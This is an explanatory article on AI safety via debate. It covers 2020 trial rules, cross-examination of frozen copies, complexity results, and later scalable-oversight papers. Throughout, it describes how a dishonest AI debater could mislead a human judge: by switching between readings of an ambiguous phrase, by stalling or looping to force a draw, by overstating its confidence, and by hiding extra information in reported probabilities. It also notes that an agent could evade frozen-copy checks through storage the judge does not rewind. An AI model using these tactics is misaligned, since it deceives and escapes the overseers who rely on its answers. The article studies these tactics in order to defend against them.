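A commenter on the write-up suggested that the problem might partly solve itself. If many debates end when one player catches the other in a lie, the player who lies more often will usually tell the first catchable lie, and so lose more often. The commenter added that this works only if judges punish false statements even when they don't matter much to the question, since a player cornered on a point will start arguing that it is irrelevant. An experiment could test whether judges would be that strict, but the team's trials always had one honest player, so they couldn't show what happens when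 both players lie.

### What a conceded objection means

A debate can end early because nobody wants to challenge anything. The judge then has to draw some conclusion from the fact that the players stopped. The team tells judges to assume two things:

- If the players had debated any of the conceded objections, the judge would more likely than not have accepted it.
- There is no obvious objection to any other claim that the judge would probably have accepted.

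Recursion can't work without something like the second assumption. In the primes example, nobody debated the number of primes between 11 and 20, so the judge has to be able to reason that the other player would have objected if the figure had been wrong.

The first assumption is the problem. Barnes and colleagues wrote that they were "pretty sure" their instructions did not correctly describe how judges should update. In their example, a dishonest player who currently has a 10% chance of winning has a reason to make any objection with more than a 10% chance of success. The honest player has a reason to challenge the objection only if that gives a better chance of winning than conceding does.

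Suppose the honest player would still win 90% of the time after conceding the objection, and the judge would uphold it only 20% of the time if the players debated it. If the honest player challenged the objection, that round would decide the whole debate, and the honest player would win it 80% of the time. So the honest player should concede, and the judge, following instructions, will conclude that the objection is probably good even though it is probably bad.

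More generally, let *h* be the honest player's chance of winning after a concession, and *s* the chance that the judge would uphold the objection in a new round. The honest player does better by conceding whenever *s* is greater than 1 − *h*. The judge's instruction is safe only if this threshold is at least a half, so *h* must be at most a half. The further ahead the honest player is, the less the judge can infer from a concession about whether the objection was good.

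Giving judges a better number for how much a concession should count can't fix this on its own. Suppose judges treat every conceded objection as valid, so that conceding now cuts the honest player's chance of winning from 90% to 60%. The honest player will then challenge the objection in the example, because 80% is better than 60%, and the objections that players still concede will be stronger on average. How judges should read a concession and when players concede therefore depend on each other. The team described this circularity but left it unresolved.

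Tactical concessions complicate the assumption about honesty. A conceded objection becomes part of the honest player's argument, so both players appear to agree on it, and judges may take agreed claims to be true. But in the example, the honest player thinks the objection is wrong and conceded it for tactical reasons. Strictly speaking, a perfectly honest player couldn't do this, so the rules give a player who wants to win a reason to stop being perfectly honest.

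### The argument over judging in July 2020

Five months after the write-up, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski raised a broader version of the problem on the AI Alignment Forum. In *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), he looked for, but couldn't find, an instruction that a human judge could follow, that makes honesty the best strategy, and that gives useful feedback while the systems are still bad at debating.

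His test case is a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and wants to know the sum of a long list. The debaters are supposed to keep halving the list, much as in the primes example. Demski tried several instructions on it:

- *Pick the answer that seems most likely to be true.* If one player lies about part of the list, the judge learns that this player is unreliable, but not that the other player's total is right. A judge who trusts neither player ends up with a few sums that they can check and many that they can't.
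- *Treat anything that nobody has refuted as true.* This rewards whoever gets the last word.
- *The first player to say something the judge can recognise as false loses.* Demski liked this at first, but then noticed that it rewards players for saying as little as possible. One player says that the sum is 92 and refuses to explain. The other says that it is 91, with 50 in the first half and 41 in the second. The honest player has given the judge two more statements to doubt, and the liar has given none.

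Paul Christiano replied the next day. He suggested that the judge's conclusion should depend on how many rounds were left when the players stopped. With no rounds left, the judge makes a best guess from what the players wrote. If *N* + 1 rounds are left and nobody has challenged anything, the judge assumes that each player could have defended each of their statements in a debate of *N* rounds.

This partly addresses the problem of a player who refuses to explain. Christiano said that if one player justifies an answer and the other neither justifies theirs nor challenges that justification, the first player wins. The player who said 92 must therefore challenge the 50 or the 41, and the players can recurse on that. The February rules also help by requiring both players to write at least two supporting claims.

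Christiano didn't think the assumption would always be true. It is false at the start of training, when the systems can't defend much. Even at the end of training, he thought, one would know only that neither debater expected to win an *N*-round debate by a significant margin. He described how much a judge can infer from two answers that are both defensible at some depth as "basically the open research question".

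He wasn't very worried about this in practice. He said judges at the time were just told to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable. The winner was usually the debater whose arguments were simple enough to support conclusively in the rounds available, because a judge can ignore an argument if its opposite would look just as reasonable. He didn't think vague instructions were holding the trials back. He gave no figures, but he was running the trials, and the team's other complaints from 2020 are about wording and about arguments too large to check. The problem with concessions probably mattered more to the theory than to the actual debates.

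Demski also worried about the depth limit. If players know how many rounds are left, they can use the last one to make claims that nobody has time to attack. In the round before that, they can make claims that nobody can refute in one round, and so on back to the start. He suggested ending debates at a random moment, so that players always expect the same amount of further scrutiny.

Christiano thought that if a player says "X because Y and Z" at the bottom of the tree, with no rounds left, the judge should accept it only if Y, Z and the step from them to X are all self-evident. Otherwise the judge should stay unsure about X and about everything higher in the tree that depends on X. He thought this also deals with circular arguments, because a player gains nothing from them if the judge is still uncertain at the end of the path.

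This works if the honest player can reach something self-evident within the limit. If neither player can, the judge is unsure about both answers, and the dishonest player has forced a draw. Demski remained sceptical for a related reason: a dishonest argument could be so deep that the players run out of time before reaching its flaw. He noticed that the February write-up ends with much the same worry.

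Participants in the thread also discussed a difficulty that the trials had avoided. In the original proposal, one system can choose its answer before the other. If it chooses the best answer and the other has to pick something different, a judge who knows the order can trust whoever went first without reading the arguments. Letting both choose at once doesn't fully solve this, because the debaters would be copies of the same network and might keep giving the same answer. Vanessa Kosoy, another participant, favoured questions with fixed options and a position assigned to each side. The OpenAI team was already assigning positions to its human players, so its judges couldn't infer anything from the order. Training AI systems on questions without fixed options would need some other arrangement.

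### Claims without their context

Recursion makes the debate smaller by discarding most of it. Christiano said in the July discussion that if a debate about X turns into a debate about Y, the judge decides on Y alone and ignores the disagreement about X. He added that the team was working on a version in which the players would return to X after settling Y, and a player who had made an untenable claim about X would eventually be penalized for it.

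As a result, under the February rules, an honest player can be right about the question and still lose because of a small mistake in one supporting claim. The player can avoid this by conceding the objection, but they have to notice the mistake in time, and the judge may give the concession too much weight.

A claim is also harder to understand without its context. In a free-text debate, the surrounding messages help the judge work out what a player meant by a phrase. After two or three recursions, the judge sees a dozen words from the middle of an argument. The judge can still read the earlier rounds, but has only a few minutes and should be concentrating on the last one. The reference notation doesn't solve this, because it guarantees only that the words are the same, not that the player still means the same thing by them.

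Barnes and colleagues noticed the problem particularly after they introduced recursion. They found it very difficult to refer precisely to a concept in 250 characters, especially one the judge had never come across. Dishonest players, who could no longer avoid answering, took advantage of this by giving an answer and then claiming to have meant whatever was most convenient for the part of the argument under attack.

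## Ambiguous wording and cross-examination

Recursion forces a dishonest player to answer, but the player can still answer ambiguously. To address this, Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination, which lets a player question a copy of the opponent from the time it wrote a statement, before it knew which part of its argument would be attacked. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that she was most pleased with this rule, and theorists have since built several results on it.

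### One phrase with two readings

The trick has a simple general form. A dishonest player wants the judge to accept a false conclusion, Y, and argues that:

1. X is true.
2. X implies Y.

Suppose the dishonest player argues that X is true (step 1) and that X implies Y (step 2), but X has at least two reasonable readings. X1 is true but doesn't imply Y, while X2 implies Y but is false. The argument is bad because no single reading supports both steps, but the next round, which decides the debate, is about only one of them. The dishonest player can therefore choose the reading that makes the attacked step true, saying that X meant X1 if the honest player attacks step 1 and X2 if the honest player attacks step 2.

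Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and, when challenged, retreats to a milder one that is easier to defend. The audience can see this happen in an ordinary argument, but the judge of a recursive debate is concentrating on the last round and may not notice that a word has changed meaning since the first.

The trick came up in debates about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. A player argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. An object's displacement is the volume of water it pushes aside. Suppose the iceberg weighs 900 grams. It pushes aside its own weight of water, so it takes up 900 cubic centimetres below the waterline, of which perhaps 800 are ice and 100 are air. Once the air escapes and water fills the hole, the iceberg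 sinks until the ice alone takes up all 900.

| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | Before (cm³) | After (cm³) | Does it increase? | Would an increase make the water rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice alone | 800 | 900 | Yes | No, the ice only replaces the air |
| Ice with the air bubble | 900 | 900 | No | Yes |

The player can defend "its displacement increases" with the first meaning and "so the water spills over" with the second.

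The honest player can try to point out the switch by saying that the original argument needed the total displacement to rise, but the opponent is now defending only a rise in the ice's share. Explaining this takes up much of a short message, and the judge has to remember two rounds to follow it. The team found that it might work sometimes but not reliably. Volume and displacement are fairly easy ideas, and the team expected much worse trouble with concepts that were new to the judge.

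### Why judges can't punish ambiguity

An obvious remedy is to make any player who says something ambiguous lose. The difficulty is that honest players are ambiguous too.

The phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" has at least twelve possible meanings. "The iceberg" may or may not include the air. "Displacement" may refer to the volume of ice under the waterline or to the larger volume that the iceberg's weight pushes aside. The iceberg also displaces some of the air around it, so the phrase could cover water, air or both. "Weight" is ambiguous too, because the surrounding air holds the iceberg up very slightly. Any of these differences can decide whether a sentence is true. An honest player with about forty words can't settle them all, and every definition introduces new words that the opponent can question.

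The honest player could handle two readings of X by asking which one the opponent meant before choosing a step to attack. Asking no longer works when explaining X exactly, along with the other terms, would take more text than the judge can read, because a second reading always remains possible.

### Questioning a frozen copy

Cross-examination takes the clarifying out of the main debate. Under the February 2020 rules it works like this:

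1. A player picks an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer and writes a question about it, of at most 200 characters.
2. The question goes to a copy of whoever wrote that text, as they were immediately after writing it. The copy doesn't know what happened later, including which objection the next round was about.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
4. The player may ask the question several times (the team suggests ten) and choose which answer to show the judge.
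5. The question and the chosen answer go into the transcript in place of an argument, with a note of who gave the answer.

The judge doesn't see the rest of the questioning, so it costs no reading time.

Asking the live opponent the same question would achieve much less, because it knows which step is being challenged and can pick the reading that suits it. The copy has to pick a reading without that knowledge. Barnes explained to Filan that the rule defines a statement's meaning as whatever its author would have said it meant if asked right after writing it.

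This definition covers only what the debaters write. In the discussion under the write-up, a member of the team was less sure how to define the question that starts the debate. A human asks that question, and its meaning might depend on things the asker doesn't yet know. In the physics trials, the question-definer settled what the question meant.

Barnes said the idea was mostly not hers. She had wanted debaters to commit themselves in advance, but had given up on making them write down every claim they might need. She discussed this with Christiano, who seems to have mentioned it to Chelsea Voss. Voss had once done a project on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, and suggested asking a version of the debater that lacked the later knowledge. Barnes and colleagues also say a conversation with Voss inspired the idea. A frozen copy of the debater can replace the full list, which was impossible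 to write, because it can supply any entry on request and the players only need a few.

Asking the same question several times can expose a copy that answers at random. If the copy is equally likely to choose either of two readings, asking ten times will produce both answers 99.8% of the time, and the honest player can show the judge the contradiction. If it gives the damaging answer one time in ten, asking ten times will produce that answer at least once about 65% of the time.

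The same arithmetic applies to honest players. Over ten questions, someone who misreads a question or words an answer badly one time in ten will give the opponent a damaging quotation about two times in three, and the judge won't see the good answers. A judge should therefore be wary of a single odd answer unless the player who quotes it can show that the other side's argument depended on it.

The rule also provided two features the team had already wanted. Players can get each other to commit to claims before the main debate, which builds a set of agreed facts the judge can rely on. Either player can also make the other take a position on a question at any time.

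### Three replies about the iceberg

In the team's iceberg argument, the honest player asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the ice. The player then uses the answer to decide which step to attack.

- If the copy usually says that it means only the ice, the honest player attacks the step to the conclusion. Water spills over only if the total displacement increases, and the opponent has said that the claim is about something else.
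- If the copy usually says that it means ice and air, the honest player attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more. The air doesn't sink lower, because it escapes.
- If the copy refuses to answer, or says that neither option is right, the honest player rewords the question to meet the complaint. If the copy still won't commit itself, the honest player shows the judge the refusal.

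The first two replies leave the dishonest player with a false step to defend. The third is less satisfactory, and Barnes and colleagues say only that they hope the honest player can deal with it. They argue that a player eventually has to make specific claims to get anywhere. A player who refuses to say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to use it later, because the opponent can quote the refusal.

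But sometimes the right answer to a physics question is that the question is badly framed, so the judge has to tell an honest complaint from a stalling one, which was already hard in free-text debates. The team thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still get around the rule.

The prime-counting example contains a smaller version of the trick, in the claim that two of the five primes up to 10 are "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are two (5 and 7), but the player has already counted 5 among the three primes up to 5. If it excludes 5, no prime is counted twice, but the only prime in the range is 7. The honest player asks for a definition using "greater than" and "less than" signs, learns that the range starts above 5 and ends at 10, and so attacks the count. If the range had included 5, the honest player would have attacked the addition.

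These examples show how the rule should work. Barnes and colleagues found the rule promising in several practical cases, and in December 2020 Barnes and Christiano listed it as the solution to ambiguity. But the players in the trials must have used a substitute, because nobody can copy a person.

### Substitutes for copying a person

The team's simplest substitute relies on good faith. If player B answers a cross-examination question in a way that player A didn't expect, the two return to the round the question was about. B confirms the answer, and they replay the debate from there so that A can make different choices. Once they finish a debate without going back, each must have been able to predict the other's answer to every question they wanted to use. This has the same effect as making both players commit to their answers at the start.

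A losing player could keep sending the debate back, and in principle the game could take exponentially long, so both players have to respect the spirit of the rule. The team considered this acceptable because the real rule was for AI systems, which developers can copy, and human players only needed a practical substitute. But it weakens the trials as a test, because a dishonest player who is supposed to try everything has to tell the opponent honestly how they will interpret their own words.

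The other substitute in the February write-up uses teams of two. A and B debate while their partners, A\* and B\*, are out of the room. A and B can write notes about what they mean, which the judge doesn't see. If A suspects that B has adjusted an answer to suit the later debate, A can challenge it:

1. B\* reads the debate and the notes up to the statement in question, and answers the same question.
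2. A\* reads the whole debate so far and both answers, and guesses which answer came from B\*.
3. If A\* guesses correctly, A's team wins the debate.

If B is still using the original meaning, the two answers should look alike, but if B has changed it, A\* should be able to do better than chance. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this design and expected it to need work.

Commenters on the write-up soon pointed out that the rules didn't cover identical answers or a wrong guess. A more serious problem was that A\* could guess blindly and be right half the time. So even if a wrong guess loses the debate, a team does better to issue a challenge as soon as its chance of convincing the judge drops below 50%. One comment called this a fatal flaw and asked for a design in which a baseless challenge almost never succeeds.

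Simple repairs caused other problems. If identical answers cancelled the challenge, a team could still use a challenge to pass on information, since A\* reads the entire debate and B\* doesn't. If each debate allowed only one challenge, a dishonest team could use it early to prevent the honest team from making one.

A commenter suggested restricting challenges to yes-or-no questions. B and B\* would both answer, and A would win if the answers differed, with no guessing. But A could then ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest people might well disagree. B and B\* could also arrange to say yes to everything. Reversing the question for one of them at random would prevent that, but only for questions that are easy to reverse. Another commenter pointed out that a clever B\* might predict how the debate had gone and give the answer B now needed.

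By December, Barnes and Christiano had removed the guessing by having a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the original statement answer the cross-examination questions. Players therefore have a reason to write clear notes about what they mean. This avoids the 50% problem but not the worry about prediction, because a teammate who hears the question "ice alone, or ice and air?" knows that the difference has become important. They also tightened the good-faith version, so that players tell each other as much as possible beforehand about how they will answer. A player who is still surprised can go back to where the term first appeared and change answers and choices of branch.

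### A computation too large for the judge to read

The team also had a theoretical argument for cross-examination. Irving and colleagues had shown that debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE. Ordinary debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because the transcript must be short enough for the judge to read, and a computer with enough memory for one transcript can work out who wins by trying every line of play in turn. Barnes and colleagues argue that cross-examination raises the limit to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Complexity theorists believe NEXP is much larger than PSPACE.

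Their example is a program that runs for 2ⁿ steps, which is about a trillion if *n* is 40. The dishonest player makes a false claim about the program's final state, which is everything in its memory when it stops. If states are short enough to write out, the players can keep halving the computation, as they did with the range of numbers in the prime-counting example. Each time, the dishonest player gives the states at the start, middle and end, and the honest player picks a half that contains an error. After forty halvings, the judge has only one step to check.

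If one state is longer than the whole transcript, the dishonest player can describe it only roughly, and a rough description fits a huge number of exact states.

This does little harm in the first round. The start of the computation leads to one exact middle state and the claimed ending requires a different one, so the honest player asks for a bit where the two differ and attacks whichever half the answer is inconsistent with. After another round, the descriptions of the earlier, middle and later states are all rough. Many versions of the middle state fit some version of the earlier state, and many fit some version of the later state, even if none fits both. This is the same problem as with X1 and X2, but with exponentially many readings, so no practical number of questions will tell the honest player which half to attack.

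With cross-examination, the honest player can question a copy of the opponent taken from the start of the debate. They might ask for bit 5,000 of the memory at step one billion. The copy doesn't know where the debate will go, so its usual answers amount to a table with one exact state for every step. Nobody could write out this table, but the honest player can act as if the opponent had. Since the final state is wrong, some row must not follow from the row before. The honest player leads the debate to that row by choosing the half that contains it each time.

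Eventually the players disagree about one step, which involves only a few bits. If the dishonest player gives the bits from the table, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If the player changes a bit to make the step look right, the honest player asks the original copy for that bit, several times if necessary, and shows the judge a contradictory answer. In NEXP problems, the debater can also choose an exponentially long solution, but the copy's answers fix that solution in the same way.

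The argument depends on two strong assumptions. One is that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which the honest player needs to find a bad step among a trillion. Barnes and Christiano later concluded that the guarantee fails without unlimited computing power.

The other is that the honest player knows what the opponent's copy would say, or at least how often it would give each answer. Barnes and colleagues justify this by saying that the debaters are copies of each other and so know all the same things. A commenter objected that copies can think about different things. Two copies of one person racing to solve separate puzzles, for example, wouldn't know each other's solutions. The reply in the thread was that the debaters would share more than their training, because they would be something like one network consulted twice, with the same intermediate calculations available to both.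 Barnes later told Filan the same thing. Nobody had built such a system for the trials, and human debaters don't have this kind of access to each other's thoughts. The players used advance notes and conversations as a rough replacement.

### A game that may never settle

If the debaters can predict each other this well, a dishonest debater needs its copies to agree, so that the opponent can't quote a contradiction, but it also needs their answer to surprise the opponent, who would otherwise attack the right step. These goals conflict because the opponent is also a copy, so anything that helps the dishonest debater's copies coordinate also helps the opponent predict them.

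Barnes and colleagues thought the resulting game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing. They illustrated this with rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of each other, teammates lose if they choose different moves, and a team can't coordinate in secret. If a team always plays rock, its opponents know this and play paper. If teammates choose at random, they match only one time in three, so they would do better to settle on one move, which their opponents could again predict and beat.

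An honest debater doesn't have this difficulty with its own answers, because all its copies can report what it meant. But it can't choose which step to attack without knowing the dishonest debater's answers, so its best move changes whenever the opponent's does.

This matters for training because the case for debate assumes that two systems playing to win will approach a stable state in which honesty is the best strategy. If no such state exists, they may keep cycling through strategies or behave unexpectedly. The team also suspected that cross-examination might create new ways to force a draw. They couldn't learn much about either problem from trials with a few people over a few months.

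### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) formally defined the rule in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In a debate with cross-examination, the debaters and the judge can question independent copies of either debater, and the copies can't communicate. The judge can also look up selected parts of the transcript instead of reading all of it.

"Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, while the judge needs far less. This removes one of the assumptions behind the NEXP argument, at least for the honest side. The honest debater must still win against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

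Two of the theorems together show what cross-examination adds. Both concern a computation of *T* steps that uses an amount of memory *S* and sometimes asks a human to judge a question of length *l*. Without cross-examination, the judge has to read complete states of the memory, so the judge's work grows in proportion to *S* log *T*. With cross-examination, it grows in proportion to *l* log *T* and no longer depends on the size of the memory, which is what the OpenAI team wanted when its players couldn't describe a state to the judge. In both cases the judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the computation is.

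The procedure is also simpler than the one from 2020. One debater writes out the whole computation, the other points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that place, so there is no need for repeated halving. This is close to Barnes's abandoned plan to have players write everything down first. It works because the theorem covers only arguments that an honest debater can write out in a reasonable time, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues give up the exponentially long arguments of NEXP. Their guarantee applies to reasoning that a person with enough patience could have checked in full.

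Another theorem allows for human judgements that vary from person to person. Suppose a model is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If the opposing model disputes this estimate, human raters look at the study. The first model wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

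Frozen copies play only a small part in this version. Many steps involve chance, so each debater asks a copy of the other for a random number, and they combine the two so that neither controls the outcome. The theorem guarantees that the judge accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time. It assumes that small errors in individual judgements can't change the final result much, and the more sensitive the result is to such errors, the more human judgements the judge needs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked a slightly altered version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They replaced the questions to copies with an outside source of randomness, so the theorem doesn't depend much on cross-examination as the OpenAI team understood it.

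For language models, they suggest running several copies or, to save compute, questioning one model with the previous messages removed. The 2020 rule instead removes later messages and keeps everything up to the statement in question. This matters for ambiguity because a copy without the sentence about the iceberg in its context can't explain what that sentence meant, even if it can evaluate whether a new claim is true.

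Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the rule differently again. At any point, a debater can erase the opponent's memory of the current context and ask the opponent whether a statement is true. The answer goes back into the main debate, and the opponent is penalized for contradicting it. This is meant to prevent "path-dependent lying", in which a debater calls a statement true on one path through the argument and false on another. That covers plain contradictions as well as ambiguous wording. The paper repeats the claim about NEXP but still lists path-dependent lying among the problems that need more theoretical work.

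More recent theory has moved further from the original rule. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use "cross-examination" for a procedure without frozen copies, in which one debater writes out a calculation and the other points to an error. They show that the judge needs to look up no more than log₂ *s* + 3 bits for a calculation built from *s* elementary logic operations. For a billion operations, that is about 33 bits, with 30 used to find the place the second debater named and three to check the operation there.

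Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe how a debater can pass on information about an unrelated matter under the 2023 rules for variable judgements and still win with a correct answer. The judge tolerates small errors in the probabilities a debater reports, so the debater can convey the information by shifting them slightly. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for deviations that persist over several rounds, which limits this but gives the judge more work.

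### Tests with language models

Language models should be much easier to cross-examine than people. A chat model's knowledge of a debate comes from the text it is given, so a researcher can recreate the model as it was just after a statement by cutting off the transcript there and adding a question. But no published experiment appears to have tested the 2020 rule with language models as debaters, and the survey of debate experiments in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* doesn't include one.

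The usual experiments are simpler. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), two models argue for three rounds by default and see the transcript so far in each round. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a proposer and a critic give speeches. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) has a stage called cross-examination, but in it a debater only chooses an objection from a list, such as that a definition is too broad, and applies it to the other side's position.

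Ambiguous wording has also come up in experiments with models, where researchers have tried a different remedy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gave each debater a specific statement to defend, one true and one false, to stop models trained to be truthful from drifting towards the same position and expressing it in different words. This settles what the two sides disagree about, but not what they mean by the terms in their arguments. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words. A judge can read all of that and compare how a debater used a word in different places, which may be one reason why nobody has felt much need for frozen copies.

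Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, come closest to putting the rule into practice. They save an AI system's state and restore it before each question, so no answer can depend on the other questions. Their method has no opposing debater. It checks one untrusted system's work on calculations whose result stays the same even if a small share of the judgements behind it change.

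They tried it with a handwritten-digit recogniser modelled on the judge in the 2018 pixel experiment, not with a language model. The largest calculation took a majority vote over about 67 million partial views of an image, and checking it required a median of 80 judgements. The trial measured how much work checking takes, while the protection against a dishonest system comes from a mathematical proof.

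Guan and colleagues prove that one system that a judge can rewind is as powerful as several systems that can't talk to each other. Complexity theorists already knew that a judge can settle NEXP problems by questioning such isolated systems, but this result fails when the calculation can use a black box, such as human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid a similar failure by having two debaters compete.

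Guan and colleagues also state that, for frozen copies to work, restoring the earlier state must erase everything the system has learned since. If a dishonest system can write to storage that the judge doesn't rewind, its earlier copy can read how the debate went and choose its answer accordingly. This is easy to prevent with a model that only reads a transcript, but it would be harder with an AI agent that keeps files, runs programs and exchanges messages with other agents.

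## The 2020 rules for judging, choosing a branch and stating probabilities

Cross-examination establishes what a debater meant by a statement, but the judge still has to evaluate the statement, and someone has to choose what the next round is about. By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had added rules for both decisions, and for debaters who are unsure of their own answers. They wrote the final version for debates between AI systems and explained each rule with a short hypothetical case instead of results. The lack of results is less of a problem here than it was for cross-examination, because a reader can check most of the faults these rules address by hand.

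### Better answers instead of true claims

The February rules had players argue about claims as if each were simply true or false. Barnes and Christiano give a standard counterexample from philosophy, "the King of France is bald". France has no king, so the sentence isn't true, and Filan suggested to Barnes that it must therefore be false. But "the King of France has a full head of hair" isn't true either, so two players could defend opposite claims and each show that the other was wrong.

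The December rules replace claims with questions. Each round starts with a question that both debaters answer. Each debater supports their answer with several sub-questions and answers to them, and may propose a different answer to any of the opponent's sub-questions. A sub-question with two rival answers can become the subject of the next round. Barnes told Filan that the judge would see only one question, two answers and the supporting material, and would say which answer was better or that they were indistinguishable.

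In February the judge already had to make a comparison, deciding whether adding an objection made a claim "more accurate and helpful". The later rule uses a comparison at every level, so debaters can give whatever answer best fits the question. If a yes-or-no question assumes that France has a king, for example, "France has no king" is a better answer than "yes" or "no". A debater who only half knows something can say so, and can beat a more confident opponent by showing that the confidence is unjustified.

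Judging answers is difficult because their quality depends on the purpose of the question, so a judge has to consider why somebody is asking. Filan is an Australian citizen who lives in the United States. If somebody wants to know where he lives and asks "Is Daniel an Australian?", then "yes" is correct but would lead them to think he lives in Australia. Barnes gave the example "Am I sitting still?", which has different answers depending on whether the person asking cares about motion relative to the chair or the Earth's motion through space.

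Once debaters can argue about purposes, they can also argue about values, for example by claiming that an answer is better because it will lead the judge to act more ethically. Barnes had seen this in American policy debate, where teams sometimes argue that the judge has a moral duty to vote for them. She remembered a team arguing that its win would make policy debate look more fun, which would benefit students.

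Filan asked why the judge couldn't pick whichever answer corresponds more closely to reality. Barnes thought this instruction wouldn't work, because the judge would still be a person making a choice, and a debater could try to convince them that following it would cause harm. She and Hubinger had discussed a deliberately silly, extreme example in which a debater drops the subject and tells the judge to choose its answer or suffer horribly. Barnes also didn't want to exclude ethics, because people will want to ask AI systems what they should do.

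The physics trials couldn't test any of this properly. Judges don't have much of a moral stake in physics questions, such as one about a melting ice cube, and Barnes said the team had basically assumed that judges would follow the instructions as written. Replacing "true" with "better" is a harmless improvement for these questions, but for advice about policy or medicine it leaves a lot to the judge's character.

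### True answers that support the wrong conclusion

A dishonest player can still answer every sub-question correctly but draw the wrong conclusion from the answers, as in the argument that treats the ice and its air bubble separately. An honest player who can only dispute individual answers then has no wrong answer to dispute.

Barnes and Christiano therefore added a "meta-debate question" to every round: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" In the ice example, the dishonest player would have to answer that the water level falls. The honest player would answer that it stays the same, and could make that disagreement the subject of the next round. In that round, the honest player can ask whether ice with a bubble in it floats higher than solid ice, a fact the dishonest player's argument leaves out.

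The February rules already allowed objections to the structure of an argument, but these were optional and shared a character limit with all other objections. With a fixed question, players can always challenge the step from the supporting answers to the conclusion, and no player can leave that step unstated.

In physics debates, the meta-debate question may be the hardest one in the round. A new round about that question has its own sub-questions and meta-debate question, so a dishonest player can defend a bad inference with more true statements and another bad inference. Each bad inference should be smaller and easier to spot than the last, but the rule doesn't guarantee that a layperson will ever reach a step they can judge.

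### Paying to choose the branch

In February the team let the dishonest player choose which dispute to pursue, as a deliberately harsh test. A fairer version lets both players propose a branch and picks one at random, but it allows a problem that Barnes and Christiano call looping. Whenever the dishonest player gets control, they ask the same question again, so the debate may never reach anything the judge can understand.

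A hypothetical example shows how effective this could be. Suppose the honest player needs four choices in a row to reach a flaw, and every choice by the dishonest player sends the debate back to the start. If a fair coin decides who chooses each round, the honest player needs 30 rounds on average to reach the flaw. With a depth limit of ten rounds, the honest player would get there only about a quarter of the time, and the other debates would leave the judge with an unresolved question.

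The team's remedy was a recursion payment, a small part of a debater's score given up for the right to choose the next disputed question. At the end of each round, both debaters state whether they are willing to pay:

- If neither will pay, the debate ends there.
- If only one will pay, that debater pays and chooses the branch.
- If both will pay, the rules select one of them at random to choose.

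Barnes explained the reasoning to Filan. A debater who knows where the opponent's mistake is can pay several times to reach it, then recover the money by winning. If the opponent has made no mistake, the debater can keep paying but will never find anything that earns the money back.

This example also uses invented numbers. A choice uses up 1 point, which nobody receives. The winner of the last round gains 10 points, the loser loses 10, and a draw changes neither score.

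| What happens | Honest debater | Dishonest debater |
|---|---|---|
| The honest debater pays four times, reaches a flaw and wins | 10 − 4 = **6** | **−10** |
| The dishonest debater pays four times, finds no flaw, and the debate is a draw | **0** | 0 − 4 = **−4** |
| The dishonest debater pays four times, finds no flaw and loses | **10** | −10 − 4 = **−14** |

Because of the payments, a branch is worth pursuing only if the chance of finding something is high enough. If failure means a draw, four payments are worth making when that chance is above 40%. Without the payments, the dishonest debater would lose nothing from the draw in the middle row, which is an excellent result for a player with a bad case.

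The judge also learns more from a debate that stops early than from a conceded objection under the February rules. If neither debater will pay for another round, the judge can at least conclude that neither expected to gain more than the price.

How well this works depends on the size of the penalty. A dishonest debater who is sure to lose 10 points if the debate stops now will accept a 1-point penalty for a draw, and can do so nine times and still do better than losing. The penalty therefore limits stalling but doesn't prevent it. A larger penalty would shorten the stalling, but would also remove the incentive to expose a deep flaw. At 1 point per choice, an honest debater who could otherwise settle for a draw has no reason to pursue a flaw ten levels down. There is probably a workable penalty in between, since ten two-way choices are enough to reach any one of 1,024 endpoints.

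All of this depends on the honest debater knowing which branch contains the flaw. An honest debater who has to guess will be penalized for choosing the wrong branch, just as a dishonest one would be.

### Honest uncertainty against overconfidence

Debaters sometimes have to state probabilities because they lack a fact or can't finish a calculation. If the debater whose answer looks better wins, honesty is a losing strategy. In Barnes and Christiano's example, a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. The higher figure looks better whenever the claim turns out to be true, so the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

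The size of the exaggeration makes no difference. A debater who said 98.1% would win just as often, and the opponent could then beat that by saying 98.2%. Two systems trained to win as many debates as possible would push each other towards claiming complete certainty about anything more likely than not.

The team's solution was a proper scoring rule, under which a debater expects the best score by reporting what it really believes. The score was logarithmic, so a debater who gave probability *q* to what happened scores ln *q*, the natural logarithm of *q*. The result of a debate is the difference between the two debaters' scores, which measures how strongly the outcome favours one debater's probabilities over the other's.

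| Outcome | How often | Honest debater (98%) | Overconfident debater (99.99%) | Honest debater's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 98% | −0.0202 | −0.0001 | −0.020 |
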